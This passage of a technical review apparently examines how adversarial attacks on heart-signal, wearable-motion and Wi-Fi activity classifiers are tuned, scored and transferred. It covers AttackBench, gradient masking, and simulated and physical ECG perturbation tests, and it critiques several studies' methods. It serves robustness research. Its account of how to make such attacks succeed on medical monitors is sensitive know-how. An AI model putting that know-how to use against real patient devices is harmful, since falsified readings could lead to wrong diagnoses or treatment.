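The size of the perturbation an attack needs, and so how noticeable it is, depends on the attack's settings as well as the distance metric. An attack that stops too early or uses the wrong step size may need a larger perturbation than necessary or fail altogether, making the classifier look more robust than it is. Most of the systematic evidence comes from image classifiers, but studies of heart signals use many of the same attacks and software packages.

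### What each setting does

The budget ε determines which altered signals are allowed. The other settings determine how well the attack searches among them.

**Step size and number of steps.** With step size α and T steps, PGD can move a sample by at most α × T. That product should be well above ε, because a random start may put a sample at one edge of the budget when it needs to reach the other, 2ε away, and every step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo. But α can also be too large. With α = 2ε, each step takes a sample to one of its two limits, so the attack can't reach the values in between.

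Each restart gives the attack another starting point but takes as much computing time as the first run. If total computing time is fixed, each of five runs gets a fifth of the steps that a single run would.

**Penalty weight.** The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a suitable c, as Wessell's sweep showed, and each value it tries uses up steps.

Many attacks use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as the loss function they try to increase. It depends on the probability the network gives the true class. Other attacks use the difference between two raw scores, sometimes divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

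**Stopping rule.** An attack that stops at its first success saves time but may return a larger perturbation than necessary. Some programs return the last perturbation they tried, even if a smaller one worked earlier.

### AttackBench: an equal number of queries for every attack

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but the networks, software and amount of computation differ from paper to paper. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 queries per image, counting each prediction and each gradient computation as one query. This limit allows 1,000 steps of most attacks.

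AttackBench enforces the 2,000-query limit without changing the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. AttackBench also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the run.

AttackBench compares attacks by the smallest distance at which they succeed, so attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε need an extra search. AttackBench runs each of these attacks ten times per image. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one value that fails and one that succeeds, then narrows the gap between them. Each run therefore gets only about 200 queries, or 100 steps.

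Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They kept the default settings but shortened most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which take 10,000 steps by default. They ran only untargeted attacks, against five networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and four for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Two of the nine networks had no defence. The paper reports 815 experiments, although its counts for the two datasets add up to 650.

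### The optimality score

To avoid depending on a single budget, Cinà and colleagues score each attack over a whole range of budgets:

1. Record the smallest distance at which the attack fooled the network on each input.
2. Plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area A under the curve. A stronger attack has a smaller area.
3. Build a "best" attack by taking, for each input, the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. Call the area under its curve A*.
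4. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best attack has fooled the network on every input, and measure both areas only up to ε₀.
5. With ρ as the accuracy without an attack, calculate:

optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − A*)

An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is the average over the networks.

For example, suppose a classifier gets four recordings right, and two attacks need these distances to fool it:

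| | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Recording 3 | Recording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Attack B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Best of both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Here ε₀ is 5 and ρ is 1. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with distances above 5 counted as 5. The areas are 3 for attack A, 3.25 for attack B and 2.75 for the best of both. Attack A scores (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.75) = 89%, and attack B scores 78%.

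When attacks are compared at a single budget, the result depends on which budget the tester picks. At a budget of 2, attack A succeeds on half the recordings and attack B on a quarter. At a budget of 3, attack A still succeeds on half, but attack B succeeds on three quarters.

Inputs that the network already gets wrong don't affect the score, because they add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. But the score is sensitive to unusually robust inputs. If recording 4 needed a distance of 50 and only attack A managed it, the scores would be 99.3% and 98.6%, leaving almost no difference between the attacks. The score is also relative to the attacks tested, so if they all work badly on a network, the least bad one can still score close to 100%.

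### Rankings across distances and datasets

These attacks had the highest scores:

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The targeted version tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result. The other three are minimum-distance attacks.

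No attack was best for every distance. PDPGD ranked first for L1 on CIFAR-10 but scored only 39.3% for L0. No attack scored 100%, so combining several would have found smaller perturbations than any single attack.

A high success rate didn't guarantee a high score. With no limit on the perturbation, the fast gradient sign method fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on 97.6% of images, but its L-infinity score was 62.9%, so it often needed much larger changes than the best attacks. The L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%, among the five worst. The query limit may have hurt it more than most other attacks, since it normally uses far more steps.

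Results also varied with input size. VFGA, a fast L0 attack, succeeded on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images, which contain 3,072 values each, but on only 63.6% of ImageNet images, which contain about 150,000. A 9,000-sample heart recording falls between the two in size.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and that none of them uses a fixed step size. They didn't test the effect of removing each feature separately, so the pattern suggests that these features improve an attack but doesn't prove that either one does.

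### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. For L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to restarts. ART used five random starts and the original code used one, so ART's version ran out of queries on the first budgets, before it could try smaller ones. Without a query limit, the extra restarts would probably help.

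An attack's original code didn't always outperform later reimplementations. For L2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 36.2% with the original code and 95.9% with the AdvLib library. For L-infinity, the scores were 39.1% and 97%. The original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of logit differences. Cinà and colleagues noted this difference but didn't swap the losses to confirm that it was the cause.

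Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack wasted queries by computing two gradients per step when one was enough. One version of DeepFool crashed on certain label numbers, and another attack crashed if any image in the batch was still correctly classified after the first step. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

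### What carries over to sensor signals

Someone testing ECG classifiers can likewise count queries, keep the smallest successful perturbation, combine several attacks and compare libraries.

AttackBench's rankings may not apply to health-sensor classifiers. It covers only images and the four Lp distances, so it has no results for the smoothness metric, the Wasserstein formula or DTW. Its starting budgets also assume pixel values between 0 and 1, but an ECG has no such fixed range.

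A query limit also doesn't account for the time needed to calculate the distance. Chen and colleagues found that a step with Soft-DTW took over 200 times as long as one with L2.

The loss that helped APGD on ImageNet uses the third-highest class score, so it can't be computed on a dataset with only two classes, such as ECG200.

### When a larger budget lowers the success rate

In 2023, Wang and colleagues varied two budgets at once on heart signals. Their attack, Wasserstein PGD, repeats three operations:

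1. Move the signal in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
2. Clip it so that no sample differs from the original by more than the L-infinity bound.
3. Reduce the Wasserstein distance by gradient descent until it is within the Wasserstein bound, or give up after a set number of tries.

The experiments used the same three heartbeat datasets as Wessell. With the Wasserstein bound fixed, the success rate rose with the L-infinity bound, then levelled off or fell. The fall was clearest on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays. On ECG5000, the rate against the convolutional network rose to 100% and stayed there. With the L-infinity bound fixed, the success rate also rose and then fell as the Wasserstein bound increased. The highest rates were 62% on ECG200, 74% on ECGFiveDays and 100% on ECG5000.

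A larger budget can't make a classifier safer. If an altered heartbeat fools the network and no sample has moved by more than 0.1, it also meets a limit of 0.2, so a perfect attack would never succeed less often under the looser limit. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack must be missing examples that it found before.

Wang and colleagues give the same explanation, that the search space becomes too large for the projection to find a good solution. One possible reason is that an early sample affects more of the running totals in the Wasserstein formula than a late one does. If all the gaps have the same sign, a gradient step on a 96-sample heartbeat moves the first sample 96 times as far as the last. With a looser L-infinity bound, the signal can start further from the Wasserstein limit and need more of these uneven steps.

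These steps can also push samples back outside the L-infinity bound, because the Wasserstein step comes last. If they do, the bound affects the search but doesn't limit the final signal. Changing it then doesn't change which signals are allowed, so both the rise and the fall in success come from the search.

A tester can correct for this by counting a recording that was successfully attacked at one budget as vulnerable at every larger budget. If an attack succeeds on 62% of recordings at one budget, at least 62% are vulnerable at any larger one.

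To compare their Wasserstein attack with ordinary PGD, Wang and colleagues gave PGD an L-infinity budget equal to the largest single-sample change in any of the Wasserstein examples. Wasserstein PGD succeeded more often in most settings, and they concluded that it was the more effective attack. But every Wasserstein example was within ordinary PGD's budget, so a well-tuned PGD would have succeeded at least as often. The comparison shows that their version of ordinary PGD missed adversarial examples within its budget.

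### Other signs of a failing attack

Sometimes an attack fails because the classifier's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking and stress that it can stop an attack without removing any adversarial examples.

Multiplying a network's raw scores by 100 is a simple way to hide its gradients. Suppose a recording scores 5 for atrial fibrillation, 2 for normal, 1 for other and 0 for noise. The scores become 500, 200, 100 and 0, and the network still gives every recording the same label. But the probability of "normal" is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero, so PGD cannot move from its starting point. An attack that uses the difference between raw scores still works, and an attacker can also estimate the gradient by querying the network.

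Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that many defences have seemed robust only because they made gradient attacks fail, and that more rigorous tests later broke them. Several patterns in the results can reveal such a failure:

- The success rate falls as the budget grows.
- The success rate stays below 100% with no limit on the perturbation. In AttackBench, one attack fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only about 40% of images even then.
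- An attack that borrows gradients from another model does as well as one that uses the target's own.
- A single perturbation for all recordings does more damage than perturbations tailored to each one, at the same budget.
- Many small steps do less damage than one large step.
- The success rate is still rising when the attack runs out of steps or restarts.

### Time-series models under matched settings

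Some of these signs appear in Kroll's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*. Kroll compared three self-supervised models, which learn to summarise signals without labels. A support vector machine, a conventional classifier, then assigns a label to each summary. Kroll used all 128 single-channel datasets in the UCR archive and gave every attack an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

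The tests covered the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, PGD and two attacks that don't need the target's gradients. One of these, the transferred attack, ran PGD on a substitute model trained on separate data. The other, differential evolution, repeatedly combined candidate perturbations and kept those that changed the most labels, ending with one perturbation for the whole dataset. The table shows the drop in accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the original accuracy, averaged over the datasets. For the transferred attack, it shows the result from the most effective of three substitutes.

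| Attack | Series2Vec | TS2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 10.8% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 21.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| PGD | 27.7% | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| Transferred PGD | 14.9% | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Differential evolution | 29.1% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Kroll writes that the basic iterative method was at least as strong as the one-step method on all three models, but on average the one-step method was stronger on TS-TCC. PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in its random start, yet it did more than twice as much damage to TS-TCC. This would make sense if the gradients around the original recordings were little help in finding adversarial examples. The transferred attack was also as strong as PGD with TS-TCC's own gradients, which Kroll takes as a hint of hidden gradients.

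On Series2Vec, differential evolution did slightly more damage with one perturbation per dataset than PGD did with a separate one for each recording. A perfect per-recording attack could always use the shared perturbation, so PGD must have missed some successful perturbations, and its result overstates the model's robustness.

TS2Vec appears to be the most robust model, and Kroll credits its training, which compares signals at several time scales. But every attack had about the same effect on it, including those that used another model's gradients, so either the model is robust or its gradients are of little use to an attacker. Its final step is a support vector machine, which doesn't come with the gradient of a neural network's loss. A gradient attack therefore needs a substitute for that step, and a poor substitute would weaken all three gradient attacks. A test with a custom loss, or with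 many more queries, could help settle the question.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the ChlorineConcentration dataset, PGD reduced TS2Vec's accuracy from 75% to 43%, a relative drop of 43%. Kroll ran each combination of model, attack and dataset only once, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance.

### What a budget of 0.1 means in a heart recording

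Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also used a budget of 0.1 on UCR data. How large 0.1 is relative to the signal depends on how the tester scaled the signal. Kroll's data are z-normalised (the mean is subtracted and the result is divided by the standard deviation). If a perturbation moves every sample of a z-normalised recording by 0.1, its mean square is 1% of the recording's variance, whatever the recording's length.

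Suppose an ECG ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts. The same ε = 0.1 then allows very different changes:

| How the tester scaled the recording | Largest change to a sample |
|---|---|
| No scaling, in microvolts | 0.0001 mV |
| z-normalised | 0.02 mV |
| z-normalised, after baseline drift raised the standard deviation to 0.5 mV | 0.05 mV |
| No scaling, in millivolts | 0.1 mV |
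| Stretched to fit between −1 and 1 | 0.1 mV |
| Stretched to fit between −1 and 1, with one faulty spike of 9.5 mV | 0.5 mV |

The largest of these is 5,000 times the smallest. For comparison, the usual threshold for a raised ST segment is 0.1 millivolts in most leads, and Jia and Liao describe 0.01 millivolts as a customary limit for attacks. Drift and faulty spikes increase the budget, so an attack may change a poor recording more than a clean one.

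Scaling a whole dataset by a single standard deviation gives every patient the same attack budget in millivolts, which is a larger share of the signal for patients whose heartbeats produce low voltages.

It also matters whether the recording is normalised before or after the attack. If software z-normalises each recording after the attack, it removes any constant offset the attacker added. A tester who perturbs the normalised signal directly assumes that the attacker can bypass this step.

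When a classifier uses several channels, a budget of the same number of standard deviations for each can allow a change that is conspicuous in one channel and invisible in another. Suppose a chest strap's ECG has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts and sensor noise of 0.01 millivolts, while its acceleration signal has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second squared and noise of 0.5. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of 0.02 millivolts in the ECG, which is twice the noise, and 0.2 metres per second squared in the acceleration signal, which is less than half the noise. Setting the budget as a multiple of each channel's noise would make the changes about equally easy to hide, though not necessarily equally harmless.

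### A budget that allows any answer

A normalised budget can allow large changes to the input, as a study of medical questionnaires shows. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data came from a US health survey, with 50 features scaled to between −1 and 1. Liu tried six attacks at seven budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, on 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly.

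Liu gives the original ranges of some features, which makes it possible to convert the budgets:

| Budget | Age (range 18 to 85) | Body mass index (range 15 to 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 years | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 10 years | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 33.5 years | 15 |
| 2.0 | 67 years | 30 |

Liu describes budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 as minor measurement errors or natural variation, but a budget in this range can change age by ten years, which is more than most people would misstate it. Liu also converts 0.4 to 24 millimetres of mercury in blood pressure, although blood pressure isn't one of the 50 features. For a yes-or-no question, turning a no into a yes takes a change of 2.0, so a change of 0.1 produces an answer that nobody could give.

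To keep the altered answers realistic, Liu checked them against 247 medical rules, such as that a man cannot be pregnant. These rules test whether such a patient could exist, but not whether the patient's risk of death is unchanged, which the definition of an adversarial example requires. An 80-year-old with emphysema is a plausible patient, but the correct prediction may differ from that for a healthy 20-year-old. Liu acknowledges that a clinic would probably notice changes made with budgets as high as 2.0 and includes these budgets as a worst case.

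A budget of 2.0 covers the whole range from −1 to 1, so an attacker can change any answer to any value in that range. The attacker could replace all of a person's answers with those of a real respondent whom the system classifies the other way, and these would normally satisfy the medical rules too. A perfect attack should therefore succeed almost every time. Liu's attacks had their highest success rates at this budget, from 57% for the fast gradient sign method to 91% for AutoAttack, a combination of attacks. Most of the remaining 9% to 43% of attempts must have failed because the attacks were too weak, not because the system was robust.

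Liu's attack settings may help explain the results. Liu ran PGD for 40 steps of ε/40, so a feature could move by the full budget only if every step went in the same direction. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Liu lists a penalty weight of 0.0001. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely worked on handwritten digits with a weight below 0.1, although the two papers may measure distance on different scales.

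It is also unclear which attacks "AutoAttack" included. *Less is more* (2025) describes the standard version as a set of attacks that need no tuning. Liu's main text lists those attacks, but the appendix lists the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini-Wagner instead. One attack in the standard version uses the loss that needs a third class, but this system predicts only two.

Liu's main results are averages over the seven budgets, ranging from 33% for the fast gradient sign method to 65% for AutoAttack. These averages would change if the list had more small or more large budgets. At a budget of 0.1, the lowest rates were 18% and 37%.

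Averaging also affects Liu's comparison of software. The average success rate was 48.5% with ART, 43.8% with Foolbox and 40.6% with Liu's own code, and Liu concludes that ART's attacks are more effective. But judging by the number of results from each source, the ART average covers all six attacks, the Foolbox average covers five, and the average for Liu's code covers four, leaving out the two strongest. If every attack had worked equally well in all three, the averages would still have been 47.5%, 44.1% and 41.7%. The choice of attacks could therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap between ART and Liu's code.

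## Tests with limited access to the model or the sensor

Most of the attacks described so far had full access to the network and could change any part of a finished recording. Someone attacking a commercial monitor may have neither kind of access and would then have to reuse an attack computed on another model or on other recordings. Researchers have tested both forms of reuse. In the first, they alter a recording using one model and give it to another. In the second, they compute a perturbation on known recordings and add it to new ones, as an attacker would have to do with heartbeats that haven't happened yet. A high success rate in one kind of test doesn't imply a high rate in the other.

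### Transfer to another model

In *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (journal version, March 2024), Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested the first form on classifiers that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from acceleration. Targeted attacks had success rates from 0% to 80%, the same range as in the 2020 preprint, *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*.

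The experiments used three public datasets. UCI contains recordings from 30 people with a smartphone at the waist, MHEALTH from 10 people with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, and Daily Log from 7 people who went about their ordinary day with a phone and a watch. Each input covers 2.56 seconds. The five attacks included the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Every targeted attack aimed to make the classifier label the input as "sitting".

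Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled the readings to between −1 and 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9, which are large budgets. The MHEALTH accelerometers measure up to 6 g in either direction, and a sensor at rest registers 1 g, the pull of gravity. If the readings fill that range, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.6 g and a budget of 0.9 allows 5.4 g.

To test transfer between models, they trained six kinds of classifier on the same data, including a neural network, a decision tree and logistic regression, and attacked the neural network with a budget of 0.5. Untargeted examples mostly transferred well. On UCI, untargeted examples from the basic iterative method fooled a support vector classifier 84.78% of the time, while targeted ones succeeded 35% of the time. The highest targeted success rate across all datasets and classifiers was 76%, and many of the targeted rates on Daily Log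 were 0%.

However, the six classifiers used 45 summary statistics of each window rather than the raw signal. The attack changed these statistics directly, so it could produce combinations that no real signal has. The test therefore shows transfer between classifiers that share a set of statistics, which is easier to achieve than transfer of an altered signal. Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size would show how many of the untargeted errors required an attack.

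The success rate also depends on the model used to make the examples. Examples made with the decision tree fooled that tree about 40% of the time but did poorly on the other classifiers. Examples made with a nearest-neighbour classifier fooled each of the six classifiers between 77% and 90% of the time.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*, found an even larger difference in networks that recognise falls, walking and other activities from the way a body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. They compared three small networks with three large ones, using perturbations whose L2 norm was 10% of the signal's. Untargeted examples made on one small network succeeded against another 57.1% of the time. The rate was 2.2% between large networks, 0.6% from small to large, and 2.5% from large to small.

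The small networks all started from the same encoder, the part that compresses the signal, which probably explains much of their high rate. An outsider's substitute model wouldn't normally share a component with the target, so a test where it does can make the target look more vulnerable to outsiders than it is.

### Transfer across people, body positions and datasets

For their other tests, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained pairs of convolutional networks on raw acceleration. They generated adversarial examples with one network and tested them on the other. The table shows the results alongside those of the between-model test.

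| Difference between the two models | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Type of classifier | mostly high | up to 76% |
| People | high, but lower on Daily Log | low, and 0% on Daily Log |
| Wrist to chest | up to more than 90% | up to 80% |
| Chest to ankle | 0% to 40% | almost 0% |
| UCI to MHEALTH | up to 40% | 0% |
| Daily Log to UCI | up to 83% | up to 12% |

The test across people used two networks, each trained on data from a different group of about half the participants. Adversarial examples made with one network often caused errors in the other, so an attacker could disrupt a classifier without data from the people it was trained on. The examples rarely produced the target label, "sitting", so the attacker could not reliably control the output.

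The tests across body positions are harder to interpret. Sah and Ghasemzadeh gave altered chest recordings to the network trained on ankle recordings. That network correctly classified only 18.75% of the chest recordings before any attack. Their untargeted score excludes recordings that the target model already misclassifies, so it covers fewer than a fifth of them. Anyone able to feed an unaltered chest recording into an ankle device would cause an error 81% of the time. A more realistic test would add the perturbation computed for the chest to a recording from the ankle.

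Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that adversarial examples transferred well from wrist to chest because the two sensors are close together, but they tested only three of the six possible transfer directions and only one target activity. They also argue that examples transfer better between models that have learned similar features, judging similarity by how well the target network classifies the source network's data. Two of their results don't fit this explanation. Targeted transfer from wrist to chest reached 80%, although the chest network correctly classified only 24% of the unaltered wrist recordings. When they split MHEALTH by person, targeted transfer was low even though the second network correctly classified 81% of the first group's recordings.

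Transfer between datasets depended heavily on the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the UCI network it was made against every time, but it fooled the MHEALTH network only 0.03% of the time. The smallest change that fools one model often fails on another, so a near-zero transfer rate from an attack without a large confidence margin is weak evidence that the target is robust.

The ranking of attacks can reverse when they are transferred to another network. With a budget of 0.25 on Daily Log, the basic iterative method fooled the source network 99.5% of the time and the one-step method 91.9%. On the UCI network, the iterative method succeeded 13.8% of the time and the one-step method 27.9%. The one-step method may transfer better because it changes every reading by the full budget, while the iterative method can change readings by less.

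Targeted transfer from Daily Log to UCI also fell as the budget grew, from 11.7% at 0.1 to 4.2% at 0.9 for the iterative method. The attack optimised its examples for the source network, and at larger budgets those examples suited the target less well, so the drop is not evidence that the UCI network became harder to fool.

### Altering a single sensor

An attacker might control only one of several sensors, such as a hacked wristband. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a test of this case on the MHEALTH dataset. The attacker knew the whole network but could change only one of eight sensor groups: an accelerometer or ECG on the chest, or an accelerometer, gyroscope or magnetometer on the ankle or wrist. The network received ten seconds of data from all eight groups.

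The researchers tried to make the classifier output each of the twelve activity labels by altering the data from one sensor at a time, using up to 50 recordings for each pair of label and sensor. They ran a version of PGD first, then a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack where PGD failed. The attack succeeded in 96.46% of up to 4,800 attempts. The success rate was highest for the ankle accelerometer, at 99.83%, and lowest for the wrist magnetometer, at 91.00%. The rate for the ECG was also among the lowest, at 92.33%.

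They report a large improvement over standard attacks, but they didn't tune the attacks equally:

| Setting | Standard version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD: budget | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| PGD: number of steps | 60 | 100 |
| PGD: step size | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Carlini-Wagner: penalty weight | 0.01 | 0.1, with up to two increases |
| Carlini-Wagner: number of steps | 200 | 300 |

Standard PGD succeeded 85% to 90% of the time with a third of the budget. The new PGD reached 89.15% on its own, so the results give no reason to think it is the better attack. Adding the Carlini-Wagner stage raised the rate to 96.46%, but that stage has no fixed limit, and some of the extra successes may have needed changes larger than 0.6.

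The changes were also much larger than the researchers suggest. They scaled each channel to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.6 is 60% of the channel's range. They call the perturbations stealthy because the average is "only 1.7%" of the data range, but they calculated this by dividing the average L2 distance, 23.1, by a range of 1,359.75, which can't be the range of data scaled from 0 to 1. A three-axis sensor contributes 1,500 values to each recording, so changing every value by 0.6 would give an L2 distance of 0.6 × √1,500 = 23.2. The average is close to this maximum, so the attack seems to have used nearly its whole budget on nearly every value. However, this explanation doesn't fit every result, because the reported average for PGD alone is 24.7, which is above the maximum.

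The ranking of sensors is also uncertain, because a few extreme readings can enlarge one channel's budget. All the test recordings came from two people, and neighbouring recordings overlap by 90%, so 50 recordings contain much less information than 50 independent ones would. The researchers compared the best and worst sensors with McNemar's test, which counts the cases where only one of two paired attempts succeeds. With at most 600 attempts per sensor, success rates of 99.83% and 91.00% can't give a statistic above 53, but the researchers report 87.43. They also give two figures for the network's ordinary accuracy, 94.3% and 98.22%.

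The high success rates suggest that a network can depend heavily on one sensor even when seven others are intact, at least for changes this large. Every comparison attack also changed only one sensor, so the study can't show how much the restriction hinders an attacker. When the researchers moved a perturbation to another sensor of the same type, it succeeded 28% to 42% of the time. Perturbations computed for the ECG succeeded only 2.8% of the time on other sensors.

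### Adding a signal during the recording

Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't reach the stored ECG and has to add interference during recording. They had no equipment for a physical test, so they simulated four difficulties: the attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, the device filters out some frequencies, the perturbation comes from a different recording, and a long attack is more likely to be noticed.

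For each of the twelve pairs of true and target labels, they computed perturbations from 10 recordings. They passed the perturbations through one of two common types of filter and added them to 100 randomly chosen recordings with the same true label, at 200 random time shifts. The success rate was between 97.45% and 100% for every pair and filter, and 99.64% overall.

These rates are for perturbations that last the full 30 seconds. When Chen and colleagues shortened them in stages to 5 seconds, the success rate dropped considerably for most pairs. It dropped least when the target was "other rhythm", which they attribute to how broad that class is. It also dropped more slowly for atrial fibrillation, perhaps because the network labels a whole recording as atrial fibrillation if one part looks like it.

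The simulated attacker still knew the whole network and the victim's true rhythm, since each perturbation was tested only on recordings from the class it came from. Chen and colleagues also set a minimum perturbation size so that the perturbations would work on other recordings, but they do not report the minimum or the maximum. Their cardiologists and lay readers judged only the attacks on stored recordings, so it is unknown whether people would notice these larger perturbations.

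Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on a live signal in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. Their classifier, which labels one heartbeat at a time, was right for 93.4% of test beats. They computed two short perturbations meant to work at any position in any heartbeat. One imitates a supraventricular beat, which starts too early in the upper part of the heart, and the other imitates a ventricular beat, which starts in the lower chambers.

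In simulation, the supraventricular version succeeded 65.4% of the time and the ventricular version 56.2%. Both required large changes. With each heartbeat scaled to a height of 1, the largest change to a sample was 0.19 for the supraventricular version and 0.40 for the ventricular version.

For the physical test, Ono and colleagues added the perturbations by wire to the ECG of one healthy participant. They ran ten two-minute trials of each version, with 40 attempts per trial, and ten trials without an attack. The classifier found about five more supraventricular beats per trial with one version, and about three more ventricular beats with the other, than without an attack. The success rates were roughly 12% and 8%, down from 65% and 56%.

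Even the figure of five is uncertain. Without an attack, the classifier mislabelled 7.8% of this participant's heartbeats, mostly as supraventricular. At 75 beats a minute, that would be about 12 false detections per trial, so ordinary variation between trials could account for some of the five. The ventricular result is clearer because the classifier didn't mislabel any heartbeats as ventricular in the trials without an attack.

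Ono and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only a few successes, because three or four supraventricular beats in a row can lead a doctor to prescribe treatment. But they counted individual beats, so their test doesn't show that the attack can produce such a run.

Limited access doesn't explain the low success rate in the physical test, because the equipment read the participant's heartbeat to time the signal and the attack used full knowledge of the classifier. Ono and colleagues suspect hardware noise and imperfect adjustment to the length of each beat, but they didn't test these causes separately. They also acknowledge that a specialist looking at the trace could become suspicious. They think the most plausible attacker is a hospital employee with access to both the device and the details of the classifier.

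The drop from simulation to the physical test is a reason for caution about the 99.64% in Chen's simulation. But the two attacks differ greatly in length and target, so Chen's might not show the same drop.

### One perturbation for many patients

Jia and Liao argue in *SCAR* (2025) that a perturbation usually needs to be larger if it has to work on unseen patients, because it can't use the details of each person's heartbeat. They cite Han and colleagues for the customary limit of 10 microvolts, but that study tailored each perturbation to its recording. Jia and Liao argue that heartbeats vary too much between people for a single perturbation to succeed within that limit.

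The argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They varied the limit on five chest leads from 20 to 600 microvolts and kept the other seven leads at 100. Even the smallest setting therefore allowed twice the usual 10-microvolt limit in five leads and ten times that limit in the rest. Testing the single perturbation and a tailored one at the same series of limits, starting at 10 microvolts or below, would show how much larger the single one needs to be.

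The limit for the five chest leads was set at 200 microvolts, where success in this experiment exceeded 90%. In the main results, the success rate for the original network was 82.46%. The table compares SCAR with a universal version of DeepFool under the same size limits. Jia and Liao smoothed the DeepFool perturbation after computing it, whereas SCAR includes the smoothing in every step.

| Network and test data | DeepFool version | SCAR |
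|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional network, original dataset | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| Residual network, original dataset | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Convolutional and transformer hybrid, original dataset | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 dataset | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing dataset | 31.12% | 35.38% |

Jia and Liao conclude that SCAR transfers better, but most of its advantage comes from the residual network. The DeepFool version did better on the hybrid, and the other differences are about four percentage points or less. The two attacks also differ in how they search for the perturbation, as well as in when they smooth it, so we can't conclude from the 58% that building in the smoothing is what helped.

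Perturbations succeeded much less often on other datasets than on the one they were computed on, and how well they transferred depended on the original dataset. A perturbation computed on Chapman-Shaoxing, which contains a lot of high-frequency noise, fooled the CPSC2018 network only 8.41% of the time. Jia and Liao suggest that training on noisy data made the Chapman-Shaoxing network rely on broad features, which left fewer transferable weaknesses.

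### Physically realistic changes

In the Wi-Fi benchmark, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes compared ordinary perturbations with ones meant to resemble real changes in a radio channel. In a real room, the values measured at neighbouring frequencies, successive moments and nearby antennas change together. An ordinary attack changes each value independently, so a transmitter might not be able to reproduce it.

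They tested three datasets, two for activities and one for recognising people by their gait. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, and the perturbation's L2 norm was 1%, 10% or about 32% of the signal's. These are the average success rates of targeted attacks over all networks and budgets:

| Attack | UT-HAR (activities) | NTU-HAR (activities) | NTU-HID (gait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57.4% | 47.6% | 33.8% |
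| PGD with physical constraints | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Universal perturbations showed a similar drop at the largest budget. Their average success rate was 48.3% without constraints and 22.4% when the perturbation had to follow the channel's correlations. Adding a second change, averaging the perturbation's updates over each batch of recordings, lowered the rate to 0.8%. Averaging alone lowered it to 31.7%, so not all of the drop came from physical realism.

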